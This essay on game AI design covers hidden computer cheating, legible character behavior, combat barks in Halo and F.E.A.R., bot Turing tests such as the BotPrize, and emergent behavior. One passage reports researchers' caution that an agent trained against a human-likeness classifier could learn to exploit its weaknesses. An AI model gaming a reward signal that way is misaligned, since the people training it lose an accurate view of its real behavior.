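Dill notes that developers disagree about what counts as cheating. One workable definition is that a game cheats when it breaks a rule the player reasonably believes applies. *Warcraft* cheated in this sense with its free armies. A shooter doesn't cheat when a guard misses on purpose, because nobody promised the player that guards would shoot their best. A discount for the computer is harder to classify, since players who choose a higher difficulty have asked for a harder game.

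Dill would cheat only if it improved the player's experience, and warns that getting caught usually makes the experience worse. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal and hard to separate from the suspicion that players feel anyway. In *Puzzle Quest*, the player and the computer take turns matching colored gems, and new gems fall into place at random. Testers insisted that the computer was cheating. In *AI cheating in Gems of War*, the game's designer, Fawkner, recalls asking them to rate the computer's luck from 1 to 9, with 5 meaning equal luck. When luck was roughly equal, they gave the computer a 7. They gave it a 5 only when the human had about twice as many lucky drops. In a second round, ten testers counted the lucky drops themselves, and nine of them undercounted their own. Fawkner was working from memory and the group was small, but the bias he describes is large. His later game,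 *Gems of War*, openly cheats in the player's favor on its normal setting by avoiding lucky drops for the computer.

PC Gamer recalls that players of the first *XCOM* remake constantly accused it of cheating against them, although it was mostly helping them. They may have had a small point. At higher difficulties, the game does cheat against players who use psychic abilities, according to Nexus Mods, which hosts a player-made modification that shows the true odds. Being open about the computer's advantages doesn't always prevent resentment. *When losing in games is NOT fun*, from Matchstick Eyes, is a first-person account of losing a strategy game to the computer's diplomatic bonus and feeling robbed, even though the bonus was displayed on the screen.

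Defenders of hidden handicaps say players want the illusion. Richard Bull, lead AI programmer on *Empire: Total War*, called game AI programmers "stage magicians", as quoted in PopMatters. West argues that a level contest between a person and a computer was never possible, and adds that the outcome isn't fixed, because a player who plays badly still loses.

These replies justify a deliberate miss better than they justify a false number. A player who reads "85 percent" in *XCOM 2* uses it to plan. If the true chance is 95 percent, the designers have deceived the player about the rules, even if they meant it kindly. The player also learns the wrong odds. On a setting without the help, a shot shown as 85 percent misses three times as often.

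*LYING TO PLAYERS*, a forum post by the hobbyist developer Red_Nova, suggests displaying the adjusted number instead. That would be honest but might not end the frustration, since the *Dispatch* team worried about players missing even at 99 percent. Developers can also reduce the randomness. In *The Gollop Chamber*, Gollop describes adding a mode to *Chaos Reborn* that removed chance from combat and spell casting. The negative reviews faded, although long-term players still preferred the more random version.

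Johnson eventually made the unequal treatment part of the rules. In his later strategy game *Old World*, the player can win by completing a series of ambitions, but the computer's empires can't. CivFanatics' *Old World designer notes #11* quotes his reasons: a surprise ending is a bad way to finish a 20-hour game, and a single-player game of this kind "always orbits the human".

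## Showing the player why a character acted

If a guard silently drops a chase after thirty seconds, the player may think the game has a bug. Developers have tools that display a character's reasoning, but the player has only the guard's movements and voice. If the guard grumbles that the intruder must have got away, the player learns that hiding works.

Legibility is how easily an observer can infer a character's goal or reason from what the character shows. Predictable behavior isn't always legible, though people often assume it is. The clearest account of the difference comes from robotics, where a person clearing a table next to a robot needs to know which object the robot is about to grasp.

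### Guessing the goal and guessing the motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion, which depend on opposite inferences. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal can quickly and confidently infer the right one from it. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this with handwriting. People make an effort to write clearly for others, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl.

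In symbols, let ξ be the robot's path from a start S to a goal G, and let Q be a point it has reached along the way:

Legible: I_L(ξ_S→Q) = G

Predictable: I_P(G) = ξ_S→G

I_L is the goal an observer guesses from the path so far, and motion is more legible when that guess is right earlier. I_P is the path an observer expects when the goal is known, and motion is more predictable when the actual path is closer to it.

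To calculate these guesses, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient motion. Every path has a cost C, such as its length. The observer expects the cheapest path, and considers other paths exponentially less likely as their cost rises, in proportion to e^(−C). The observer's guess at the goal then follows from Bayes' rule:

P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ P(ξ_S→Q | G) × P(G)

The probability of a goal depends on how likely the goal was beforehand and how likely the path so far would be if that were the goal. The observer picks the goal with the highest probability.

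Suppose a guard may head for either of two doors, and the player considers them equally likely. The guard takes a step angled to the left. Guards going to the left door take such a step 60 percent of the time, and guards going to the right door 20 percent (these numbers are invented). The probability of the left door is now

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

The guard then shouts, "I'll check the left door!" Developers call a short spoken line like this, which tells the player what a character has noticed or decided, a bark. If guards shout it on 95 percent of their trips to the left door and 5 percent of their trips to the right, whatever their first step looked like, the probability rises to

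0.75 × 0.95 / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 98%.

Legibility and predictability can conflict. Say the doors are 10 meters ahead of the guard, one 2 meters to the left and the other 2 meters to the right. If the player considers only the length of the shortest remaining route to each door, the odds in favor of the left door are e^d, where d is how many meters closer the guard is to the left door than to the right one. The guard could walk straight to the left door, or first swing out until it is 3 meters to the left and then turn in.

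| Route to the left door | Length | Probability of left door, 5 meters forward | Likelihood relative to straight route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.2 meters | 68% | 1 |
| Swinging wide | 10.9 meters | 88% | 0.48 |

The wide route makes the guard's goal clear sooner, but a player who already knew the goal would consider that route only about half as likely as the straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same conflict in experiments with novice users, who watched a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human.

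Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a robot could exaggerate its motion away from the expected path. Legibility increased significantly within that limit, but beyond it the motion confused people and made them less confident about the robot's intent. A bark avoids this problem because it can reveal the guard's goal without changing its route.

The model is harder to apply when the observer is new to the situation. Dragan and Srinivasa say a key challenge is finding out what each observer thinks the robot is minimizing. In their model, the observer also chooses from a list of possible goals, which someone playing a game for the first time may not have.

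### No hidden states

In the slides for their 2002 talk, Bungie's Butcher and Griesemer listed "hidden states" among the ideas they had discarded for *Halo*. A hidden state is information inside the program that affects a character's behavior but that the player can't perceive. The notes to the talk, which a *Halo* fan site posted under the heading *They're Random, Baby!*, explain that when players don't understand a character's decisions, the character seems much less smart and is harder to learn about and predict.

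Bungie showed a character's state through speech, posture and gesture. A character that was sneaking moved differently from one that was running away. Even the aliens' speech could convey a mood, although some of it was English played backwards. The team also kept characters' decisions simple, mostly plain cause and effect, and gave each decision its own animation and dialogue. If an animation couldn't convey what a character had decided, it should at least alert the player that the character had made a decision.

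Gaze took little effort to add. Each character tracked interesting things nearby and looked at them, so it would turn toward a newcomer, watch a friend walk by or inspect a dead body. A stealth guard that looks at an open door before walking over shows the player what caught its attention.

Bungie also made each alien species a caricature. Grunts are cowards, while Elites are aggressive and rarely hide unless the player does. According to *They're Random, Baby!*, this makes behavior easier to remember and new behavior easier to identify and predict. In Bayesian terms, the caricature gives the player sensible starting probabilities. A player who sees a Grunt run can guess that it's scared before working out what scared it.

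Dill mentions other games, *The Sims* and *Zoo Tycoon*, that place icons over characters' heads to show their internal state. *Creatures*, a game about raising artificial animals, used a "puzzled" icon when an animal changed its mind. People often change their minds, but when a game character does, players tend to suspect a faulty algorithm. The icon showed them that the change was deliberate.

In *Skin Deep*, small question marks usually appear over the noises and smells that can attract a pirate. Even with these icons, a pirate could switch its attention faster than players could follow, so Blendo Games made pirates wait one second before switching to something new. When several explosions go off in quick succession in the same place, a pirate notices only the first. The pirates respond to less information, but players can see what they are responding to.

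### Warnings before an attack

An enemy with a sword usually draws it back before swinging. Animators call this preparatory movement anticipation, and Jungbluth (2010) applied the principle to game design in *Adding Weight to Your Game Design Part 2*. In a game, the movement also gives the player time to respond.

A blog post, *Combat design in video games* (2021), gives a rule of thumb for how early an enemy must show an attack. It puts a player's reaction time at 0.25 seconds, or about 8 frames at 30 frames a second. If a block starts working 10 frames after the player presses the button, the enemy has to show the attack at least 18 frames, or 0.6 seconds, before it lands. Any delay between the button and the screen adds to that. If the wind-up lasts only 12 frames, the player can't react in time to block and has to anticipate the attack. *What IS an enemy attack?* adds that the later hits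 in a combination can come so quickly that players have little time to react to each one.

The player also needs to know which attack is coming. *Sekiro*, a game about sword fighting, shows a danger symbol and plays a sound before attacks that need a special response. The enemy's pose then shows the kind of attack. According to Game Developer's *Designing for difficulty readability in ARPGs*, open hands mean a grab, which the player should sidestep, and a weapon pulled back means a sweep, which the player should jump over. Because open hands never turn into a sweep, the pose is much stronger evidence than the guard's angled step, which guards sometimes also take on the way to the other door.

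In *Slay the Spire*, the player fights monsters with a deck of cards. Before the player chooses any cards, icons show exactly what the enemy's next attack will do. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Slay The Spire saved digital card games from stagnation*, the design lead, Anthony Giovannetti, said this gave the player perfect information and "expanded the strategy space a lot". The sequel kept the icons and added more. Untapped.gg's *How to Read Enemy Intent in Slay the Spire 2* describes a swirly arrow over an enemy that is about to flee. This warning gives the player one turn to kill or stun the enemy. The arrow makes the enemy's next action legible, so players can plan around it even if they had not predicted that the enemy would run.

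### Barks, and what players miss

Characters in *Halo* talk constantly during a fight. Butcher and Griesemer's slides list 57 kinds of event that could prompt a line, such as seeing an enemy or throwing a grenade. These led to 166 types of dialogue, which 12 characters spoke in 5,147 recorded lines, about 31 for each type. *Not-Silent Jay* (2002), a news post on a fan site, reports that Bungie's audio team later counted 153 categories and about 5,600 combat recordings.

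Hundreds of events arrived every second, so the program had to discard nearly all of them. It filtered them by priority, context, uniqueness and relevance, then chose at random among the suitable types of dialogue. Nearby characters could reply. The slides describe the dialogue as "used for flavor only", which presumably means no character acted on what another shouted. Dill says the same of barks in general. When a character yells "Grenade!", the line is for the player, and the program informs the other characters by passing messages in the code.

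Writers also need to add lines for special situations without breaking the ordinary ones. *GDC 2012 talk on dynamic dialogue* (2012) summarizes Elan Ruskin's talk on how the studio Valve did this in *Left 4 Dead 2* and other games. Every line has a rule listing the conditions it requires, and the program uses the most specific rule that applies. A character under attack at the circus can say a line written for that situation, and uses a general line anywhere else. Characters can also break off a conversation if attacked.

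But players miss much of this. For its playtests, Bungie had 25 to 35 people who had never played *Halo* and weren't dedicated players try the game for an hour while the designers watched, then fill in a survey. Grunts run away when an Elite dies, and at first none of the testers noticed. The team kept adding clues. By the time the game came out, every Grunt fled every time, screaming and waving its hands above its head, and half the time one of them shouted, "Leader Dead, Run Away!" According to *They're Random, Baby!*, Bungie still estimated that less than a third of players made the connection.

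That figure is a developer's guess about the finished game, but the team had watched many people play. Players may miss the rule because Grunts panic so easily. If Grunts run from many things, a player who sees one running can't easily tell why. Their exaggerated fear makes them easy to understand in general, but it also makes this rule harder to spot. Players in the middle of a gunfight may also not be looking for a rule. Bungie concluded that half the players will miss something the first three times, even when the team has made it as obvious as it can.

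Players also find meanings that nobody intended. Early *Halo* enemies paused after seeing the player and before recognizing them as an enemy, so that the player could strike first or back off. Testers thought the pause was a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character. Bungie might have kept the pause if the characters had shown a reason for it, such as squinting or muttering "Who's there?", though the experience with the Grunts suggests that many players would have missed that too.

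### The soldiers of F.E.A.R.

*F.E.A.R.* (2005) is a shooter whose enemy soldiers became famous for their teamwork and radio chatter. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Dark Signal*, Craig Hubbard, one of the game's developers, said the chatter began when the team made the enemies call out their own behavior, because players weren't noticing all of it. Someone then suggested that the enemies also call out the player's location. Hubbard loved the idea but dreaded the technical problem it posed.

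In the system that *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes, each soldier had its own planner, and a separate coordinator grouped nearby soldiers into squads and sent them simple orders, such as moving to cover while one of them kept firing at the player. A soldier could ignore an order for something more urgent, such as fleeing a grenade. Orkin saw no point in building this if the player couldn't tell that the soldiers were coordinating. A later chapter by Orkin, *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, gives the team's philosophy as "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen."

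Wherever possible, the team wrote exchanges between two soldiers. When a soldier was hit, a comrade would ask for his status and he would answer. A soldier who stayed put under fire risked looking stupid, so he could shout, "I've got nowhere to go!" The programmers attached the lines to various places in the code by hand, and needed a lot of trial and error to avoid mistakes such as a soldier asking for the status of a comrade whose limbs an explosion had just blown off.

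The last survivor of a squad would say he needed reinforcements. The game had no mechanism for sending any, but players who continued through the level soon met more soldiers and assumed he had called them.

### Accurate and convincing signals

The main objection to this signaling, illustrated by the last survivor's line, is that a bark can give a reason that played no part in the program's decision. A signal is convincing if it makes the player confident about a character's goal or reason, and accurate if what it conveys is true. Dragan and Srinivasa's definition of legibility requires both, because the observer has to infer the correct goal. A false bark can therefore be convincing without making the character legible.

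In the example of the guard with two doors, a player's confidence can far exceed their accuracy. Suppose a programmer picks the guard's shout at random, so that it has nothing to do with the door. A player who trusts the shout as much as before will be 98 percent sure of the left door after the angled step and the shout, but will be right only 75 percent of the time. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception. A robot that can calculate which motion will lead an observer to infer the right goal can also calculate which motion will lead the observer to infer a wrong one.

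Most of the speech in *F.E.A.R.* falls between these extremes. Orkin quotes a player who was impressed that the soldiers gave each other orders and "actually DO what they're told". The orders were real, but the coordinator had sent them through the code, and the program chose the spoken words only after the squad's decision. Such a line accurately describes what the squad is doing but gives a false impression of how the soldiers communicate. "I've got nowhere to go!" is an accurate explanation if it plays when the soldier has looked for better cover and found none, but only an excuse if it plays whenever a soldier under fire stands still.

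Players supply much of the false reasoning themselves. *Halo* players, for example, assumed the enemies knew they were guarding a particular switch, and Bungie was happy to let players believe it. According to the notes, the team "mostly faked" strategic goals to make the enemies feel like opponents instead of obstacles. Dill thinks as long as a character behaves reasonably, players will invent explanations far more complex than what the program is doing.

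In a game that aims to give the player an experience, a signal often only needs to be convincing. A false signal becomes a problem when the player uses it to plan, as with the false hit chances in *XCOM 2*. Someone who hears the last soldier call for help may take a risk to kill him quickly, even though no help is coming. In *Slay the Spire*, players plan the whole turn around the displayed attack, so a false display would ruin the game.

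Orkin proposed tying speech more closely to the program's decisions by having the planner treat each spoken line as an action, with conditions for saying it and an expected effect. For example, a soldier would shout "Look out! Grenade!" when a grenade was heading for a comrade, and would expect the comrade to move away. A call for reinforcements would also need an effect, so the developers would have to either build a way for reinforcements to arrive or write in an effect they knew would never happen.

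## Believability, human-likeness and intelligence

The last soldier of a squad in *F.E.A.R.* calls for reinforcements that don't exist, which makes him seem more alive but doesn't improve how he fights. Developers who claim that seeming alive matters more than playing well often have such cases in mind. Their claim is hard to test because people use "believable" in two senses and "intelligent" in at least two.

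Believability is how alive or human a character seems to an audience, whatever produces its behavior. *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (Tencé, Buche and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea to the arts. Joseph Bates, a pioneer of research on believable agents, connected it with the suspension of disbelief, and two Disney animators called the goal "the illusion of life". Such a character convinces through its personality, feelings and intentions, and may have to exaggerate them so the audience can follow.

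In a multiplayer game, a character can also create the illusion that another person is controlling it. Tencé and colleagues use "believable" only in this narrower sense, which is more clearly called human-likeness. Intelligence can mean how well a character plays, or how clever players think it is.

A character can be believable, human-like or intelligent without being the other two. A *Halo* Grunt that runs off screaming seems alive, but it's easy to kill and nobody would think a person was controlling it. AlphaGo played Go superbly, and the champion it beat compared it to a wall. AMIS, a bot that students in Prague built for the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*, convinced two of five judges in a 2008 contest that it was a person. It had no personality to portray, and its programmers had deliberately made it play worse.

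*Breaking Players' expectations* (2025) measures perceived intelligence and believability on separate scales. The intelligence scale uses word pairs such as foolish and sensible, while the believability scale uses statements about the character, such as that it interacts socially with others.

### Tougher enemies look smarter

Bungie asked *Halo*'s playtesters how difficult and how intelligent the enemies were, once with weak enemies and once with tough ones. Butcher and Griesemer gave the results in their 2002 slides:

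| Testers' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |

The slides don't give the number of testers, but the percentages fit Bungie's playtest groups of 25 to 35 people. Every percentage for the weak enemies is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 testers, 2 of whom answered "very intelligent". The percentages for the tough enemies roughly fit 28 testers, 12 of whom gave that answer. If these counts are right, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about once in 200 tries.

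The gap is therefore probably real, though its cause is less certain. Butcher and Griesemer discuss it under the heading "Lifespan" and sum it up as "Tougher = Smarter". An enemy that dies within two seconds never gets to take cover, throw a grenade or flee, so a tougher one may look smarter because players see more of what it can do. Players may also judge an enemy to be smarter when it beats them. It is unclear from the slides whether Bungie changed anything else between the tests.

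From a studio playtest like this, developers can learn that a version of their game works better for newcomers in the first hour, but they can't isolate the reason unless they change one thing at a time. Bungie's questions were also about perceived intelligence, and a tester could call an Elite very intelligent without feeling that it was alive.

### The BotPrize

*A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes the BotPrize, a contest in which AMIS competed. Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and Hingston replaced the conversation with a fight in a computer game. The contest tested only whether a bot could appear human, so Hingston did not claim that a successful bot would be intelligent.

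In 2008, each of the five judges played ten-minute matches against one human and one bot at a time, until they had met all five of each. They rated each opponent from 1 (a not very humanlike bot) to 5 (a human). To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges. Hingston switched off chat, gave all players the same body and random names, and cut weapon damage to a fifth so that judges had longer to watch. The humans were fairly skilled students who played for a small cash prize and had no reason to help the judges.

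No bot passed the test. The bots AMIS and ISC convinced two judges each, and a third bot convinced one. Every human had a higher average rating than every bot, but only three of the five humans would have passed.

ISC scored more points in the game than any other player, human or bot, but came eighth out of ten in human-likeness. Judges were often wrong when they relied on skill or predictability. One judge marked down a human who was very good but "ran in perfect circles around me". Stupid behavior, such as getting stuck on a wall, was a more reliable clue. It always came from a bot, as did a lack of aggression.

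Because the panels took a lot of work to organize, *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) moved the judging into the game by altering one of its guns. A player fires it in one mode at suspected bots and in another at suspected humans. A correct guess kills the target and earns 10 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary kill. A wrong guess kills the shooter and costs 10 points. Players can judge each opponent only once, and both modes look and sound the same to bystanders.

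A player whose guess has probability p of being right gains on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points.

At 60 percent confidence, that is 2 points, twice the value of an ordinary kill, so players have a reason to judge even when they are fairly unsure. The pass mark also changed, and Arrabales and Muñoz explain that a bot now passed if more than half of the judgments wrongly labeled it human.

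### Two bots that borrowed from people

Two bots passed in 2012. MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, scored 52.2 percent, and UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, scored 51.9 percent. The other four entrants scored between 16 and 36 percent. According to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*, the human players averaged 40 percent.

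According to TechRaptor, MirrorBot recorded the players around it during the match and, if one of them wasn't attacking, replayed that player's movements. A person who stopped and stepped sideways would see the bot do something similar, which looks like a social response. The bot didn't need a model of how people move, because it copied whoever was in front of it.

In *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen describe UT^2 as a list of modules in order of priority, similar to a behavior tree. When the bot got stuck or switched to exploring, it replayed the movement of a human recorded near the same spot in an earlier game. If the replay failed, it tried another recording, and if it had none, it used ordinary pathfinding. Using the recordings made the bot get stuck less often.

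For combat, the team evolved a neural network, keeping the versions that dealt more damage, took less and hit fewer walls. Evolution alone would have produced perfect aim, so the team made the bot less accurate when it moved fast or fired from far away. They also made it imitate human grudges. Schrum told UT Austin News that people will chase a particular enemy even when it's not in their interests.

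Both winners only narrowly passed 50 percent. Schrum and colleagues report 23 judgments of MirrorBot and 27 of UT^2, so 12 of MirrorBot's and 14 of UT^2's must have been "human". If one judgment of each bot had gone the other way, both would have finished below 50 percent. With so few judgments, MirrorBot's underlying rate could plausibly be from about 33 to 71 percent. Miikkulainen said the result was "not a fluke", and UT^2 had also won a warm-up contest a month earlier. The two winners were clearly better than most of the other entrants, but the evidence that either could fool people more than half the time is weak.

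### Why the humans scored so low

One possible reason is that most of the players were bots. GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test* lists four humans, four of the game's built-in bots and the six entrants in the final, so each human would have faced three humans and ten bots. Someone who called every opponent a bot would have been right 77 percent of the time and gained about 5.4 points per judgment. A player who knew these proportions should have answered "human" only if a person was more than 3.3 times as likely as a bot to behave the way the opponent did.

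However, UT Austin News reports that there were about as many bots as humans, which would remove this bias. Even if GamesBeat's numbers are right, the bias would have lowered everyone's score, so it can't explain why two bots scored higher than the humans.

The players' aims may explain more, since programmers had built the bots to pass for human while the people were mainly trying to win. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) mentions a prize for the judges whom other judges found most human, so the people did have some reason to act human, but they had to do it while fighting. A bot can hold grudges and miss distant shots throughout a match, and so fit the common idea of a human player better than many humans do.

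In 2012, Gizmodo cited the human score as an objection to the contest, and it is a good objection to the pass mark. If real people score 40 percent, a bot that scores 52 isn't indistinguishable from them, and the 50 percent line has no special meaning. The humans did outscore four of the six entrants, so the test still measures something, namely how well a player matches other players' idea of a human. Interpreting the result requires the scores of actual people as a baseline.

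Text-based Turing tests have the same problem. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human in 73 percent of conversations when it was told to adopt a persona. In an earlier experiment, judges recognized real people as human only 66 percent of the time.

### Judging from the sidelines

The contest skipped 2013. Conscious Entities' *The bots are back in town…* (2014) announced its return that year with a second method of judging. Players still judged with the gun, but the organizers also had people judge recorded play on a crowdsourcing platform. Hernández-Orallo explains that spectators can concentrate on judging because they don't have to stay alive or score points.

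Spectators can't test a player, though. In 2008, one judge found a map-specific trick for escaping from opponents. The bots kept falling for it, but the humans worked it out and countered it. Someone watching a recording could notice this difference only if a player happened to try the trick.

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, took the spectator's approach further. They trained two agents to run to a target in a large commercial game. Sixty people watched pairs of videos and chose the one they thought was more likely to show a human. Both agents reached their targets reliably, but viewers correctly identified the human in 84 percent of comparisons with one agent and 77 percent with the other.

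Oddly, the agent that was easier to tell from a human also seemed more human-like to viewers who compared the two agents directly. The two studies had different participants, and Devlin and colleagues suggest that judgments of human-likeness may depend on what else the viewer has seen. If so, scores from different tests can't be compared directly.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar test in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, with a simulated hand that opened doors, hammered nails, twirled a pen and moved a ball. One ordinary trained agent opened the door 96 percent of the time, but viewers complained about its weird wrist and said it was "glitching its hand through the door handle". The researchers then cut recordings of people into short movements, compressed these into a small library, and trained agents to choose from it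 instead of controlling every joint at every step.

With this library, the best agent passed for the human in 39 percent of direct comparisons, up from 24 percent without it. A perfect imitation would score 50 percent. The agent's average success across the four tasks fell from 68 to 52 percent, although two other learning methods became both more human-like and more successful. In a separate ranking, the same agent won 71 percent of its comparisons and real people won 74 percent. Both scores include comparisons with much weaker agents, so the small gap does not show that the agent was almost as convincing as a person. The test had only 19 viewers and did not involve a game.

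Human judges are slow, so researchers have also tried to automate judgments of human-likeness. The best of Devlin and colleagues' programs distinguished humans from agents 85 percent of the time, but none could reliably predict which of two agents people would find more human-like. The researchers advise against using such a program as a reward in training, because an agent could learn to exploit the program's weaknesses.

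Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, trained a network to tell human players from bots using records of a tactical war game. It identified 81 percent of the human players, and was right 87 percent of the time when it classified a player as human. Some of the differences between people and bots are easy to see. In one match, the computer's soldier shot through a comrade to kill the last enemy, which won the game but is something people rarely do. A network can also use differences that no player would notice, so a bot that it detects may still seem human to the people it plays against.

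*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a review of work on characters driven by language models, found no shared benchmark for believability. Studies used success rates, measures of text overlap and various questionnaires, often with no common baseline. A well-characterized NPC can also score poorly on a general questionnaire. In *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025), two characters in a virtual reality game scored poorly on part of a believability questionnaire. The developers counted the low scores as a success because they had meant one character to be taciturn and the other to be nervous and awkward.

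### Does believability matter more than intelligence?

According to Hingston, Jason Hutchens, a lead programmer at Interzone Games, argued in a 2008 talk that if something in a game has to look intelligent, the appearance is enough, and he preferred to call this "pseudointelligence".

Appearance can affect enjoyment on its own. Hingston describes an experiment with the role-playing game *Neverwinter Nights* in which all the participants played against the computer, but the experimenters tricked one group into thinking their opponents were people. That group reported more immersion and enjoyment. The experimenters changed only what the players believed, so neither the opponents' skill nor their behavior can explain the difference. A stealth guard can't benefit in this way, since the player knows that nobody is controlling it.

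Evidence about behavior is harder to interpret. In another experiment that Hingston describes, players enjoyed fighting bots trained on recordings of human play more than standard scripted ones. They also found the trained bots more challenging, so the extra enjoyment could have come from the human-like play or from the added challenge. *Halo*'s tougher enemies looked smarter, and most testers who faced them found the difficulty about right.

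Passing for human can conflict with playing well. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the Turing test discourages great intelligence, because a program that is too clever reveals that it isn't human. AMIS's programmers made it worse on purpose, as did the developers of many of the opponents in earlier sections. But all these characters needed some competence before their developers could usefully weaken them. The bots that got stuck in corners in 2008 didn't convince anyone that they were human, and a guard that walks into a wall doesn't seem alive either.

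The developers' claim is therefore right about skill that players can't see or don't want, but wrong if it means that skill hardly matters. A proper test would change how alive a character seems while keeping its skill the same, then do the reverse, and ask players which change they enjoyed more. None of these experiments did that. If a guard still gets stuck on doors, the developer should fix that first. Once the guard can find its way around and give the player a decent chase, a puzzled look or a muttered line will probably add more than a better search algorithm.

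## What counts as emergent behavior

Developers add some lifelike details on purpose, such as a puzzled look or a muttered line. Characters can also seem alive because of behavior nobody planned, as when the marines in *Halo 3* huddled after losing their leader. Developers call such behavior emergent, but the term has no agreed meaning. *The Demystification of Emergent Behavior* (2009) describes emergence as a collection of ideas about how complex behavior can arise from simple rules. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) cites Bankes's complaint that the term is often poorly defined and that no general algorithm can determine whether emergence has happened in a simulation.

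For game characters, a narrow definition works best: emergent behavior results from several rules interacting, and no one wrote a rule specifically for it. Suppose guards in a stealth game investigate noises, and running makes noise. A guard who runs after the player will then attract nearby guards, although the designer wrote no rule for calling for help. If the designer notices this behavior and keeps it, it's still emergent, because it comes from the two rules about noise.

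The guards could also gather for reasons that don't count as emergence. The designer might have given each guard a one-in-two chance of joining any chase. Nobody could predict which guards would come, but the behavior would be random and authored, not emergent. Or an ordinary programming error might mix up two positions and send the guards to the player instead of to a noise at the gate.

The studio might also have trained the guards, which then learned that arriving together earned more reward. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) uses "emergent" for both the foraging of ant colonies and the abilities that neural networks acquire as they grow. Nobody programmed either directly. But learned behavior is much harder to trace to its causes, so it helps to distinguish it from emergent behavior.

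*Amorphous Fortress* (2023) broadens the term in another way, to include games that adapt to the player. Its example is the director in *Left 4 Dead*, a program that adjusts the game to the players' performance. If designers wrote the rules for those adjustments, the adjustments are authored, however much they vary from one session to the next.

### A test for surprises

*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, proposes a test for emergence in systems that imitate living things. A designer builds the system from simple local interactions, and an observer who knows the design describes what the whole system does. The behavior counts as emergent if it surprises the observer because its link to the local interactions isn't obvious.

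One example is an artificial ant that moves one square at a time over a grid. When it lands on a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. When it lands on a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. Nothing in these rules is random. On an all-white grid, the ant's first four moves trace a small square, and the fifth lands on a square it has already painted. Thousands of moves later, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that goes on indefinitely.

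The result of this test depends on the observer. A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls will end up following walls, but Ronald and colleagues don't call this emergent, because anyone who knows the two rules can easily deduce it. They say that simulated flocks of birds were a clear case of emergence in 1987 but may no longer pass, since the technique has become familiar. This is awkward for a developer, because the flock still works the same way. Both behaviors are emergent under the narrow definition, which doesn't require surprise.

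Ronald and colleagues also warn against calling every surprise emergent. When a bank's accounting program does something odd, they point out, the programmer prepares for overtime with the debugger. A game developer can sort surprises by asking two questions:

1. Did every rule work as written?
2. Did the surprise come only from the way the rules combined?

A surprising behavior is emergent if every rule worked as written and no single rule explains the surprise. If a rule failed, there is a programming error. If every rule worked but one of them explains the surprise by itself, the cause may be a random choice or a forgotten line in a script. A rule works as written if it does what its author would say it does, because every program literally does what its code says, even when the code is wrong.

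Two famous cases suit this test well because the programmer who fixed the fault in each has publicly explained it, which is not true of the anecdotes about the role-playing game *Oblivion*.

### The dead cats of *Dwarf Fortress*

In *Dwarf Fortress*, the player manages a colony of dwarves in a simulated fantasy world. Tarn Adams writes all the code, which had reached 711,000 lines by 2021 (Stack Overflow, *700,000 lines of code, 20 years, and one developer*). A player with the username FortunaDraken reported in *Cats dying for no reason* (3 December 2015) that two cats had died covered in vomit, with no record of a fight. The player had confined one of them to a food store that held no drinks.

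Adams had just added taverns, where dwarves drink from mugs and sometimes spill them. In PC Gamer's *Dwarf Fortress' creator on how he's 42% towards simulating existence*, he explained how the new taverns had set off a chain of older rules:

| Rule | Where it came from | Effect on the cats |
|---|---|---|
| Liquids stick to creatures' feet | Code from about eight years earlier that let creatures track blood around | Cats picked up spilled alcohol on their paws |
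| Cats lick themselves clean and swallow what they lick off | Adams reasoned that real cats must swallow something, since they get hairballs | Cats swallowed the alcohol |
| Whatever a creature swallows while cleaning counts as a full dose | Adams hadn't balanced the number, because it didn't matter at the time | A few licks counted as a whole mug |
| Alcohol affects any creature with blood, according to its size | The symptoms came in with work on venomous creatures | A whole mug could kill a cat |

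The case passes both parts of the test because every rule, including the one about the dose, worked as Adams had written it, and none would have killed a cat by itself.

The chain was lethal because of the old assumption that a cat licking its paws swallowed a full mug of alcohol. Suppose a dwarf is twelve times the size of a cat, and a cat's paws pick up a fiftieth of a mug. Licking them clean should then affect the cat about as much as a quarter of a mug affects a dwarf, but a full mug would affect it as much as twelve mugs affect a dwarf. A sensible simulation would therefore make the cat slightly tipsy, and it died only because the dose was wrong.

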